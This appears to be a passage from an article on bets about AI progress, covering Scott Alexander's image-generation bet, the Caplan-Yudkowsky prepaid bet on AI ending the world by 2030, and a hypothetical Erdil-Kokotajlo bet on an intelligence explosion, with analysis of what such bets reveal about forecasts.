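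Scott Alexander has already won a smaller bet. In June 2022 he bet a commenter on his blog $100 that within three years AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly. One was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that had a key in its mouth. To win, he needed an AI to get every detail right in at least one of ten attempts, for at least three of five such descriptions. Alexander declared victory after three months, then withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right. He had correctly predicted how fast image generators would improve, but people who expect AGI at very different dates could have made the same bet.

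Bets about catastrophe have a worse problem, because nobody can collect if everyone is dead. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan dealt with this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in advance. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. For Yudkowsky this works like a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could borrow $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would owe only $147 in 2030, also adjusted for inflation, and he wouldn't have to repay that loan if the world ended either. The bank loan would therefore be better for him however likely he thought extinction was, so the terms of the bet are little evidence of how likely he thought it was.

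Erdil and Kokotajlo could make a more informative bet on an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo could pay Erdil $35 for a promise of $100 if it happens. Based on their own probabilities, Kokotajlo would expect to gain at least $15 and Erdil would expect to gain $15. But Kokotajlo would collect only after an intelligence explosion, when he might be dead or AI might have made almost everything cheap. He could reasonably insist on paying less than $35, and an outsider couldn't tell how much of the reduction reflected doubt about his forecast.
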